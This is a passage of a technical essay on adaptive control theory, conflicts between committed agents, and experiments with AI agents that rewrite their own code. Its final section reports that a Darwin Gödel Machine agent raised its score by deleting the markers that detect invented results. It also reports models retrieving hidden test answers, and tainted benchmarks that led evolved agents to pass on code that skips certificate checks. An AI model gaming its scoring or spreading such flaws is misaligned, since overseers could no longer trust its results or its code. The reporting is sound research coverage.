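| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then instability |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | output settles with an error, k_y drifts, then instability |

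The drift comes from the multiplication in the update rule. Suppose the error contains a wave a·sin(ωt + δ), and the signal that a gain multiplies contains b + c·sin ωt. Their product has a nonzero average, ½·a·c·cos δ, which the update rule adds up over time, so the gain moves steadily in one direction. At 16.1 radians per second, the moving gain also produces a growing wave in the controller's output. The plant inverts this wave, so the controller's correction reinforces the wave it should cancel.

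A constant command leaves the gains free to drift. To hold the output at 2.0, the plant needs a steady input of 1.0, and any pair of gains that adds up to 0.5 supplies it. The pairs (−0.65, 1.15) and (−18, 18.5) both meet this condition, but the second makes the loop unstable. In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström described such a line of equally good settings and said that disturbances push the gains along it. A sinusoidal command reduces the line to a single pair of gains.

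The first run uses a large command at the worst frequency. Rohrs and colleagues say they chose the amplitude so that instability would appear in a reasonable simulation time, and they accept that restricting the commands would prevent instability caused by commands. But disturbances cannot be restricted, and in their simulations with a constant command, a sinusoidal disturbance caused drift at every frequency they tried. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance only makes instability take about four times as long to appear. Filtering the output error did not help, because it only lowered the frequency of the input that destabilises the system.

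In an MIT report of the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other kinds of control. The report also corrects errors that two colleagues found in the original simulations. By 1985 the group had softened its verdict and accepted adaptive control where "safety nets", such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable, could guarantee stability.

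### What the remedies guarantee and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a **dead zone**, which stops adaptation while the error is small. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) updates the gains normally when the error is above a threshold Φ and holds them constant otherwise. In the example with the disturbance v, setting Φ to at least the largest possible value of v/m switches adaptation off exactly where the proof fails. The designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance, and the controller will never adapt to remove errors smaller than the threshold. Unmodelled lags are harder to handle because their effect grows with the signals. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) scales the signals to treat the lag as a bounded disturbance, but this still guarantees bounded behaviour only if the lag is small enough.

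**Leakage**, also known as σ-modification, adds a continual pull towards zero, so the rule for the plant at rest becomes dθ/dt = γ·y² − σθ. With the same noise as before and σ = 0.005, the gain levels off at about 2 instead of rising by 36 an hour. But when there is no error, the leak halves the gain about every 140 seconds, even if the plant still needs it. The output of a plant that is unstable without feedback would then grow until the error rebuilt the gain. Engineers call this sudden instability after a long calm period "bursting".

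*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) lists further drawbacks of leakage. With leakage, the system can respond poorly while it settles, and the gains no longer reliably estimate the true parameter. The error provably stays within a bound, but the bound depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer can't calculate it in advance.

**Projection** confines each gain to a range that the designer sets beforehand. For the Rohrs plant, a floor of −10 on k_y would stop the slow drift well before −17. Stopping the drift does not by itself prove the loop safe, since in the first run the loop went unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that is stable for the linearised system. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals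 bounded for any command, for a class of plants that includes this one. Bounded signals can still swing widely, and a designer who sets the range wrongly may exclude the gain the plant needs.

The proof came some thirty years after the counterexample. According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems had remained an open problem since the foundational work of the early 1980s. The thesis and *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, both offer solutions for linear plants whose complete internal state the controller can measure, which is a demanding condition.

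**Persistent excitation** means giving the system commands varied enough to distinguish one set of gains from another. Under ideal assumptions, errors then shrink exponentially, which gives the system some tolerance for disturbances and unmodelled lags. Rohrs and colleagues warn that this tolerance may be extremely small. They also note that the high-frequency commands that made their own runs fail count as sufficient excitation by the usual measure, so the variation has to be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. This method requires continually disturbing the system so that it can learn.

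Åström's alternative was to monitor the excitation and, when it is too weak, either add a test signal or switch adaptation off. He compared this to the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Researchers are still studying how to decide when to stop adapting. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) addresses this question for machinery that damps vibrations.

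### Why practitioners remained wary

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argued that some practitioners' distrust of adaptive control was warranted. He reviewed a series of methods whose defects were not immediately apparent and usually showed up as unexpected instability. He covered the MIT rule, bursting and the Rohrs counterexample, as well as the more general problem that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers.

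An adaptive controller can make itself unstable by acting on a newly improved model, as the Rohrs plant shows. An engineer who runs the plant at a low gain and fits a formula to the data will get something very close to 2/(s + 1), and the fit will be excellent. According to that formula, a gain of −20 is safe and would give a faster response. But the data, though accurate, contain almost no information about how the plant behaves at a high gain.

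A later review, *Challenges of adaptive control*, says that engineers now understand these failures and have ways to mitigate them. It distinguishes them from difficulties intrinsic to virtually any adaptive algorithm, which designers have often overlooked.

### Applying control theory to software

Filieri and colleagues set out a process, based on control theory, for designing adaptive software. Developers choose measurable goals, find the settings that the program can change at run time, model how those settings affect the goals, and derive a controller from the model. They then analyse the complete loop for stability, accuracy and robustness, and return to an earlier step if the loop falls short. The process is attractive because it offers a formal guarantee, under precise assumptions, before anyone runs the system.

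Most attempts to apply ready-made control theory to software have reportedly achieved very limited results, for two main reasons. A program's behaviour is hard to express in a suitable mathematical form, and software engineering lacks methods that treat controllability as a primary concern. Developers can do without a full model by combining standard control blocks and tuning them through experiments, but this gives weaker guarantees because it is hard to predict how the blocks will interact.

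Working in discrete steps is a fairly minor difficulty. The server example was already discrete, and Rohrs and colleagues obtained analogous instabilities for discrete-time algorithms. Nonlinearity causes more trouble. In the simplest queueing model, the mean response time is 1 divided by the difference between capacity and arrivals. If a service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 50, adding capacity for one more request a second shortens the mean response time by about 0.4 milliseconds. If it receives 90, the same addition shortens it by about 9 milliseconds. A loop that sets capacity from response time therefore has more than twenty times the gain at the heavier load. A gain of 0.1 in light traffic becomes more than 2 in heavy traffic, which exceeds the stability limit even without delay.

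In *What Can Control Theory Teach Us About Assurances in Self-Adaptive Software Systems?*, Litoiu, Shaw and colleagues (2017) doubt that the classical methods apply directly to most practical adaptive software. A single command to a motor has a clear effect, whereas an adaptation plan may involve a sequence of changes with long lags and uncertain consequences. They recommend using control theory as a source of design questions. For example, where a full model is impractical, developers should at least know whether increasing a setting raises or lowers the result. If extra servers overload a shared database, adding them slows responses, so the gain in effect becomes negative and the error grows however small the loop's adjustments are.

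Self-modification adds a difficulty that the classical plant did not have, because the program can change the behaviour its controller was designed for. Filieri and colleagues mention models for systems that switch among a fixed set of alternatives. These could cover a service that exchanges components its developers have already written, provided somebody has modelled each one, but not a service that writes its own components, because there is no list of alternatives to analyse. When such a service replaces a component, measurements from the old one have the same weakness as the low-gain data from the Rohrs plant.

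Control theory also has ways to handle conflicting goals. Filieri and colleagues describe two. The goals can be ranked so that the controller satisfies the most important first, or combined in a cost function that specifies acceptable trade-offs. Both methods need a designer who knows all the goals and a controller with the authority to pursue them together. The speed agent and the budget agent in the web service have no such designer or controller.

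## What theory says about agents with conflicting commitments

Neither the speed agent nor the budget agent in the web service was faulty, but customers suffered because each kept its commitment. Agents that easily give up their commitments when they meet resistance are hard to work with, though, because other programs can plan only around behavior that persists.

### What a commitment is

*Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) describes two robots choosing between two exits. The first robot sees the second heading for exit 2, so it chooses exit 1. But the second robot is only collecting something at exit 2 and intends to leave by exit 1, so both end up at exit 1. Watching the second robot did not reveal its plan. If it had announced that it would use exit 1 and then kept to that, the first robot could have planned around it.

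Commitments also keep an agent from deliberating endlessly. An agent with limited computing power can't keep reweighing every option, so it has to settle on a goal, look for ways to reach it and turn down work that would interfere.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made this idea precise by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central concept is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal G, relative to a motivation M, if three conditions hold:

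1. It believes that G is false now.
2. It wants G to become true eventually.
3. It will go on wanting this until it believes that G is true, that G can never become true, or that M is false.

An agent might have to get 20 extra servers ready for a sale that starts on Friday. It may stop when the servers are ready, when the supplier has none left, or when the shop cancels the sale. Without the third condition, it would go on ordering servers for a cancelled sale. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) calls this kind of commitment fanatical. Even with all three conditions, the agent will do the same if nobody tells it about the cancellation, because it acts on the information it has stored.

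Jennings objected that this definition combines a commitment, which is a pledge, with the rule for reconsidering it, which he called a convention. Separating them lets a designer change the rule without changing what a commitment means. In one of his sample conventions, meant for agents on a slow network, an agent drops a commitment when it has succeeded, when success is impossible or when the motivation has gone. If it succeeds, it informs every agent with a related commitment. If it gives up, it informs those that strongly depend on it, and the others only if the network has spare capacity.

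Both accounts describe the internal state of an agent, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. The computer scientist Munindar Singh developed a public form, in which a commitment is a relationship between two parties:

```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

C(hosting agent, shop agent, shop pays by noon, 20 servers run by 1 p.m.)
```

The debtor owes the creditor a result if a condition comes true. Here the hosting agent is the debtor and the shop is the creditor. The commitment starts out conditional, becomes unconditional if the shop pays by noon, and expires if it doesn't. Once the shop has paid, the hosting agent discharges the commitment by having the servers running at one o'clock, or violates it by failing to. Before then, the debtor can cancel the commitment (perhaps with a penalty) or delegate it to another debtor, and the creditor can release the debtor or assign the benefit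 to someone else. Anyone with a record of the payments and the servers can check what happened without knowing what either agent believed.

### Sound commitments that combine badly

Telephone engineers met such conflicts, which they call feature interactions, long before anyone built a web service out of agents. Suppose a subscriber has call waiting, which plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, and call forwarding on busy, which sends a second call to a colleague. Each feature works when tested alone. But when a call arrives while the subscriber is on the phone, both features respond to the busy signal, and the exchange can't both hold the new call for the subscriber and send it to the colleague. In Singh's notation, the two commitments have the same condition and incompatible results, so the conflict doesn't appear until that condition is true.

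Features belonging to different people can conflict too. A subscriber who has barred calls to a number may still reach it by ringing someone whose telephone forwards there. The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. An exchange with 100 features has 4,950 pairs to check, not counting groups of three.

Conflicting commitments can fail in several ways, and an engineer needs to know which one has occurred because the remedies differ.

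In a **deadlock**, each agent waits for another to act first. For example, a release agent promises to install the new version of the web service once the database agent has converted the data, and the database agent promises to convert the data once the new version is running. Neither condition ever comes true, so both commitments remain conditional and neither agent violates one. A monitor that checks only for violated commitments will therefore not detect the deadlock.

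In **endless switching**, the agents keep acting but never finish, because each one's action gives another a reason to act. The speed and budget agents do this when they repeatedly start and stop the same ten servers. The system doesn't have to return to its starting point. For example, two pricing programs that each set their price from the other's can push both prices up without limit.

An agent is **overcommitted** when it has promised more than it can deliver. A hosting agent with 50 servers might promise 20 to each of three customers because the customers rarely need their servers at the same time. Jennings requires an agent's commitments to be consistent with one another, as far as the agent knows, which rules out promising the same unshareable resource twice. The rule covers only a single agent's promises, so it would not stop three agents from each promising 20 of the same 50 servers.

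Finally, an agent can **keep a commitment after the reason for it no longer applies**. Suppose the hosting agent holds 20 servers in reserve until the marketing agent reports the end of the sale, but someone shuts down the marketing agent on Saturday. The report never arrives, so the servers stay in reserve indefinitely. This failure is easy to miss because the hosting agent is doing what it committed to do.

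### Three networks that can never settle

The internet consists of thousands of independently run networks, which exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network tells its neighbours which route it uses to reach a destination, and ranks the routes it learns from them however it likes. This ranking works as a commitment to use the preferred route whenever it is available.

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, studied an abstract version of this arrangement. An assignment of routes is stable if every network has the route it ranks highest among those its neighbours currently make available. They showed that some rankings allow no stable assignment at all, using a four-network example called BAD GADGET. Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*, give a version with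 only three networks around a destination, 0:

- Network 1 prefers the route through 3 to its own direct route.
- Network 2 prefers the route through 1 to its own direct route.
- Network 3 prefers the route through 2 to its own direct route.

No other routes are allowed, so the route through a neighbour exists only while that neighbour is using its direct route. Suppose network 2 starts with the route through network 1, and the others start with their direct routes.

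| Step | What changes | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | direct | through 1 | direct |
| 1 | 1 takes its preferred route | through 3 | broken | direct |
| 2 | 2 falls back | through 3 | direct | direct |
| 3 | 3 takes its preferred route | broken | direct | through 2 |
| 4 | 1 falls back | direct | direct | through 2 |
| 5 | 2 takes its preferred route | direct | through 1 | broken |
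| 6 | 3 falls back | direct | through 1 | direct |

After six steps, the networks are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. No other sequence of moves would end it, because no stable assignment exists. In a stable assignment, each network would use its neighbour's route if that neighbour went direct, and go direct itself otherwise. Network 1 would therefore have to do the opposite of network 3, which would have to do the opposite of network 2, which would have to do the opposite of network 1. But if network 1 goes direct, then 2 does not, so 3 does, so 1 does not. Assuming that network 1 does not go direct leads to a contradiction in the same way.

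Testing the networks in pairs would not reveal the problem, because any two of them settle immediately without the third. Smaller or slower corrections would help two controllers that overcorrect the same quantity, but not these three networks, because they have no stable state to approach.

Even when stable assignments exist, timing can determine whether agents reach one. Griffin and colleagues include an example with two networks that each prefer to route through the other rather than directly. It has two stable assignments, each of which gives one network its first choice. If the networks move one after the other, they settle. If both switch at the same moment, neither still has the direct route that the other needs, so both switch back. This is a race condition, and the cycle can continue for as long as they stay in step.

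Finding such conflicts in advance is hard. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete. A proposed assignment can be checked quickly, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. Their proof turns a logical formula into a system of connected networks. Each variable becomes a pair of networks with two stable assignments, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause becomes a group of networks that settles only if at least one variable makes the clause true. The whole system then has a stable assignment exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula, so a fast test for stability would also be a fast test for whether a formula can be satisfied, which nobody has found.

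They also found a warning sign, the dispute wheel. This is a ring of networks in which each has a route of its own but ranks a route through the next network in the ring at least as high. If the rankings contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment, the protocol always reaches it, and the network still settles after any number of links fail. Some systems with a dispute wheel also settle. One example, BAD BACKUP, has a unique stable assignment until a single link fails, which could take years, and then has none.

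Checking for dispute wheels requires knowing how every network ranks its routes, and networks don't widely share those rankings. Griffin and colleagues note that route switching caused by conflicting policies looks the same as switching caused by a defective router. A common countermeasure penalises routes that change too often, but this only slows the cycle.

### Committing first as a strategy

An agent can also make a commitment to force another agent to give way. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 10 by crashing.

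The drivers crash if both throw away their steering wheels. Suppose each does so with probability p before seeing what the other does, and anyone who still has a wheel swerves. Throwing the wheel away then has an average payoff of (1 − p) − 10p, and keeping it has an average payoff of −p. The two are equal when p is 0.1. If both drivers use that probability, neither can do better by changing their own, but they crash in an average of one game out of a hundred.

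Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could get into such races with far higher stakes. In his argument, an agent that chooses only by expected consequences, whatever happened in the past, gives in to credible threats and makes threats when it expects them to work. It therefore gains by committing before it learns of others' commitments, and the pressure to be first makes it commit while it still knows very little. "First" refers to the order in which agents learn about one another, which may differ from chronological order.

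Self-modification makes this worse because a program can make a commitment permanent by deleting the release condition from its own code, whereas people find it difficult to bind themselves for life.

Agents can cause a disaster even when none of them is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. The first considers it bullying to demand more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Both are respectable definitions of fairness. Suppose the two systems have to divide 100 servers, of which the first can use at most 50 and the second can use all 100. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the first and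 67 to the second. If each insists on its share under its own definition, they need 117 servers, and each will regard the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that they had held up over time. He answered the objection that intelligent systems would foresee the danger by saying that the incentive pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to foresee it. He answered the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people by saying that software can make more devastating commitments and prove them more easily, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation.

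A more fundamental reply is that a well-designed agent can make early demands unprofitable. Suppose two agents have to share $10, and one regards $5 each as fair. If the other demands $6, the first agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less on average than the fair share of $5, however early it was made. However, about one such demand in six leaves both agents with nothing. In the example of the 100 servers, the first system would follow the same rule and accept the demand for 67 about three times in four, which is much better than certain conflict.

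The rule removes the incentive only for agents that know about it and respond to it. An agent that made its demand earlier, expecting everyone to give in, will not withdraw it. That agent could even have committed to rejecting compromises by the same reasoning that led the first agent to reject bullying. Extending the rule from this simple game to a general theory of decision has also proved difficult.

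*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a simpler solution, in which an agent can resist the influence of another's commitments by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own. Within days, the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The narrower claim that remains is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the method may stop the overlap from escalating into disaster.

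In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, described another approach called a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The rough idea is to make conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as though the harm were unchanged. In Chicken, the drivers could move to a simulator but agree to drive exactly as they would on the road. They would still collide in one game out of a hundred, but nobody would get hurt.

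The second half of that agreement is essential. If each driver's loss from a crash falls from 10 to 2 and the drivers adjust to it, each throws away the wheel half the time, and they crash in one game out of four. The average loss from crashes then rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per driver per game. The approach is attractive because the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. The Center also warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, may lock in incompatible commitments before adopting this approach.

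### Priorities

A simple ranking of the two commitments resolves the telephone conflict over the busy signal. Call waiting goes first, and the exchange forwards the call if nobody answers within ten seconds. Ranking their commitments would also stop the speed and budget agents from switching the same servers on and off, provided both accept the ranking.

The three networks show why that proviso matters. Each has perfectly clear priorities, but the priorities form a circle. A common measure of cost prevents this. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the costs of the direct routes, and c13 the cost of the link from network 1 to network 3, with c21 and c32 defined in the same way. If every network preferred its neighbour's route because it was no more expensive, the following would hold:

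```
c13 + d3 ≤ d1
c21 + d1 ≤ d2
c32 + d2 ≤ d3
```

Adding the three inequalities cancels the terms for the direct routes and leaves c13 + c21 + c32 ≤ 0. That is impossible if every link has a positive weight, so the circle cannot arise. Griffin and colleagues prove the general case in the same way.

Requiring networks to rank routes by a common measure limits their freedom. Feamster and colleagues proved that if networks may choose their rankings independently and hide routes from any neighbours they choose, guaranteeing that routing will settle essentially requires them to rank routes by length. Allowing a network to prefer a route two steps longer than another is enough to make instability possible.

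Less rigid priorities exist, but they can conflict with business decisions. Under one well-known set of rules, each network must prefer routes through its own customers. In 2001, the network AboveNet lost its connection to the customers of another network, PSINet, and bought access to them from Verio. The rules would then have required Verio to prefer AboveNet's routes to certain destinations over any others, even though AboveNet had become a customer for a different purpose.

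Priorities also introduce starvation, in which a low-ranking commitment is never acted on. If speed always outranks the budget, the budget agent has no effect. A commitment that has lost its purpose also does more damage if it ranks high.

### Renegotiation

Agents that can renegotiate can escape a deadlock. The release agent could offer to install a version that works with both the old and the new data, and the database agent could then go ahead. A hosting agent that has promised 60 servers but owns 50 could ask one customer to wait until the evening. Fixed priorities cannot produce bargains like these because they only determine which agent loses.

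However, commitments are less useful if they can be renegotiated. A customer who has planned around having 20 servers at one o'clock gains little from the hosting agent's promise if the agent can reopen it at half past twelve. Agents may also exaggerate their needs or hold out for better terms. In Chicken, removing the steering wheel gives a driver no advantage if the driver can put it back, so an agent that expects a race to commit first has a reason to refuse renegotiation.

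Jennings notes that negotiating a convention for every dependency at run time would slow agents down significantly. A designer may prefer to prescribe one convention for the whole system, even though it would fit some cases less well.

### Release conditions

An agent that checks whether the reason for its commitment still holds will stop reserving servers for a sale that has ended. A time limit is cruder, but it works even when the agent that should have reported the end of the sale no longer exists. A time limit can also break a deadlock. But if the release agent and the database agent both stop waiting after an hour and restart at the same moment each time, they will keep deadlocking and retrying forever. Random waiting times make this less likely.

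Agents whose release conditions are too generous rarely finish anything. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, outperformed more cautious ones no matter how fast their surroundings changed. But a more sophisticated convention was considerably more valuable when the surroundings changed quickly.

The other danger is that a partner doesn't know about the release. In a team searching for a lost object, the agent that finds it is at first the only one that knows the search is over. Cohen and Levesque's later definition of a joint goal therefore requires an agent that privately concludes the goal is finished to adopt a new goal of making this mutually believed. Mutual belief means that everyone believes it, believes that everyone else believes it, and so on without end. Jennings points out that agents cannot achieve this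 if messages may get lost or arrive at an uncertain time. However many messages and replies they exchange, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived. This hardly matters in a search, but it matters much more when two agents must abandon a joint action at the same moment or not at all.

### A common arbiter

An arbiter that must approve every commitment can prevent overcommitment, break deadlocks by choosing which agent goes first, and stop endless switching by overruling one of the agents. For the speed and budget agents, it would decide once whether the web service gets 50 servers or 60, and neither agent could reverse the decision.

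The arbiter can do this only for agents that it knows about and that obey it. Jennings also points out that keeping even one agent informed of everything may use up the network's capacity, that the arbiter becomes a bottleneck, and that the other agents become unusable if it fails. Waiting for the arbiter's permission also adds delay to any feedback loop that needs it before acting.

On the internet, an arbiter would need rankings that the networks prefer to keep private. Even with those rankings, it would still have to solve the NP-complete problem, and any assignment it imposed on the three-network ring would be one that at least one network wanted to leave.

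Griffin and colleagues describe an extended protocol that needs no arbiter. It attaches to each route a history of the changes that led to it. When conflicting policies cause switching, the history contains a cycle that identifies the networks involved. The protocol can then suppress such routes automatically, which guarantees that route selection will settle. In the three-network ring, at least one network would lose the route it prefers, and the history doesn't show why that network should lose its route rather than another.

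## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite their own code

Most of the failures described so far come from proofs, simulations and hypothetical web services. Researchers have also begun running AI agents that rewrite parts of their own code, and publishing what the rewrites did.

The Gödel machine would have to prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, but none of these agents has to. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice. For instance, a tool for running tests may help one language model and confuse another. Their system makes the change and then measures the result.

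### A fixed model in an editable harness

Most of these systems share a design. A language model does the reasoning and stays the same throughout the experiment. The agent may edit only its harness, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. The system tests each new version on a benchmark, a set of tasks with automatic scoring, and keeps the versions and their scores in an archive. The next edit can start from the latest version or an older one.

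*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several variations, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a version by how well its descendants perform. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a software problem, as adaptive software in the strict sense would. The systems below make their changes between rounds of testing, when no user depends on the result.

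### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a deliberately simple agent that has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests repairs to existing Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. Each generation has five steps.

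1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks a version from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Every version keeps some chance of selection.
2. **Diagnosis.** A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark run and proposes one new feature, written as a programming task.
3. **Editing.** The parent carries out that task on its own code, which produces a child.
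4. **Testing.** The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two goes on to 200.
5. **Storing.** The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents or for keeping versions in the archive.

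Two of the edits, for example, replace the tool that overwrites whole files. Version 6 can edit single lines or pieces of text, and it rejects a change that leaves the file less than 30% similar to the original. Its text replacement changes every occurrence, so an agent that changes 42 to 100 will also change 142 to 1100. Version 24 replaces a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once, and otherwise reports an error. Many later improvements build on version 24. Both edits are ordinary Python, and a programmer can find the weakness in version 6 by reading it.

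### How large the gains are

After 80 generations, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The full Polyglot benchmark is the better guide, and on it the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best version scored about seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks, while the first version scored about the same on both. Researchers can expect a drop like this when they pick the highest of many noisy scores.

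Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When the first version made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The evolved harness also helped models that were not used to evolve it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The edits also helped on benchmarks that were not used to select them, though by very different amounts. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

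### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM's diagnosis step follows instructions that its developers wrote for coding tasks, and the agent cannot change them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program in which a task agent does the work and a meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, the hyperagent still could not change how parents were chosen or how scoring was done.

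On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM, with the median score of five runs rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. They did better than the original DGM in other fields. When predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, they went from 0% to 71% correct. When writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training, they raised their score from 0.060 to 0.372. The original DGM had a median of zero on both tasks.

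The first agent scored 0% on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The DGM reached 59% and 0.348 when the researchers rewrote its diagnosis step by hand for the new tasks. The hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant, so letting the program edit its own improvement procedure did about as well as having an expert adapt it.

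Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had learned anything that would help with a new kind of task. They took hyperagents evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze their meta agents and gave them 50 attempts to build a grader for mathematics Olympiad solutions. Their graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, while the original meta agent's graders stayed at 0%. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the task agent, so most of the useful learning was in the meta agent, which makes the edits.

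In longer runs of 200 generations, without freezing, the advantage nearly vanished. Runs that began with the transferred hyperagents reached 64% and runs from scratch reached 61%, again not a significant difference. The learned procedure helped early on, but the experiment doesn't establish that it leads to a better final agent.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

Selecting agents by their benchmark scores improves whatever the benchmark measures. Language models sometimes report the result of a tool they never ran, such as a test that supposedly passed. In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to reduce these false reports. The scoring relied on markers to detect invented results, and one version of the agent improved its score by removing the markers. A web service that measures its own speed could appear to improve in the same way if it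 stopped recording its slowest responses. Blocking the agent's access to the scoring program does not prevent this if the program depends on evidence that the agent's own code produces.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that Hyperagents and the DGM both set up Polyglot-style tasks in a way that could leak the answers. The hidden tests and reference solutions were absent from the agent's working files but remained in the project's version history, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved them. The older models behind the published Polyglot scores may never have done so. The developers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. A leak matters more in an evolving system than in a single test, because a version that finds the answers gets a high score and is then more likely to become the parent of later versions.

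### Evolution on tainted benchmarks

Roesner and Kohno mainly studied deliberate tampering. Following Thompson's argument about corrupted compilers, they asked whether a tainted benchmark could make an agent pass a security flaw on to its successors. The main flaw was code that skips checking a website's certificate, which lets an attacker impersonate the site.

The experiments covered the DGM, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) by Robeyns and colleagues. Here, SICA mostly edited its coding agent's instructions, and three language-model reviewers commented on each proposed change. Each agent evolved on a tainted or a clean benchmark, then attempted ten held-out tasks three times each. The agents had no reason to skip the check on these tasks. The table shows how many of each evolved agent's 30 solutions were unsafe.

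| System | Model | After tainted benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | not run |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | not run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

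The flaw appeared in seven of the eleven evolutions on the tainted benchmark and in none of the eight on the clean one. The sample is these 19 evolutions, because although we can learn a lot about one evolved agent from thirty of its solutions, we learn little about how often evolution would produce a similar agent.

The DGM showed the effect only after Roesner and Kohno changed its diagnosis prompt. They call the change substantial and say that a real attacker could not have made it. In preliminary experiments with the original prompt, which calls for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, the DGM produced none of the code-writing tools through which the flaw could spread. Even with the new prompt, only one of the three models produced unsafe solutions. The experiments therefore don't show that the published DGM has this weakness. SICA and Hyperagents needed no such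 change to their prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote safe code in the altered DGM but unsafe code in the other two systems, so a capable model alone does not ensure safe code. The model and the harness often changed together in the study, which makes it harder to tell which feature of the harness caused the difference.

The flaw also appeared in tasks that looked quite different. In five tasks where a secure connection was incidental, such as installing a package, the affected agents wrote unsafe code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts. A second flaw, skipping a digital signature check, appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the altered DGM, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA. None of the three had shown it before evolution.

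Roesner and Kohno then let one affected agent from each system evolve further, for up to ten generations. The figures are again the number of unsafe solutions out of 30.

| Further evolution on | DGM, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tainted benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| the clean benchmark | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| a general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
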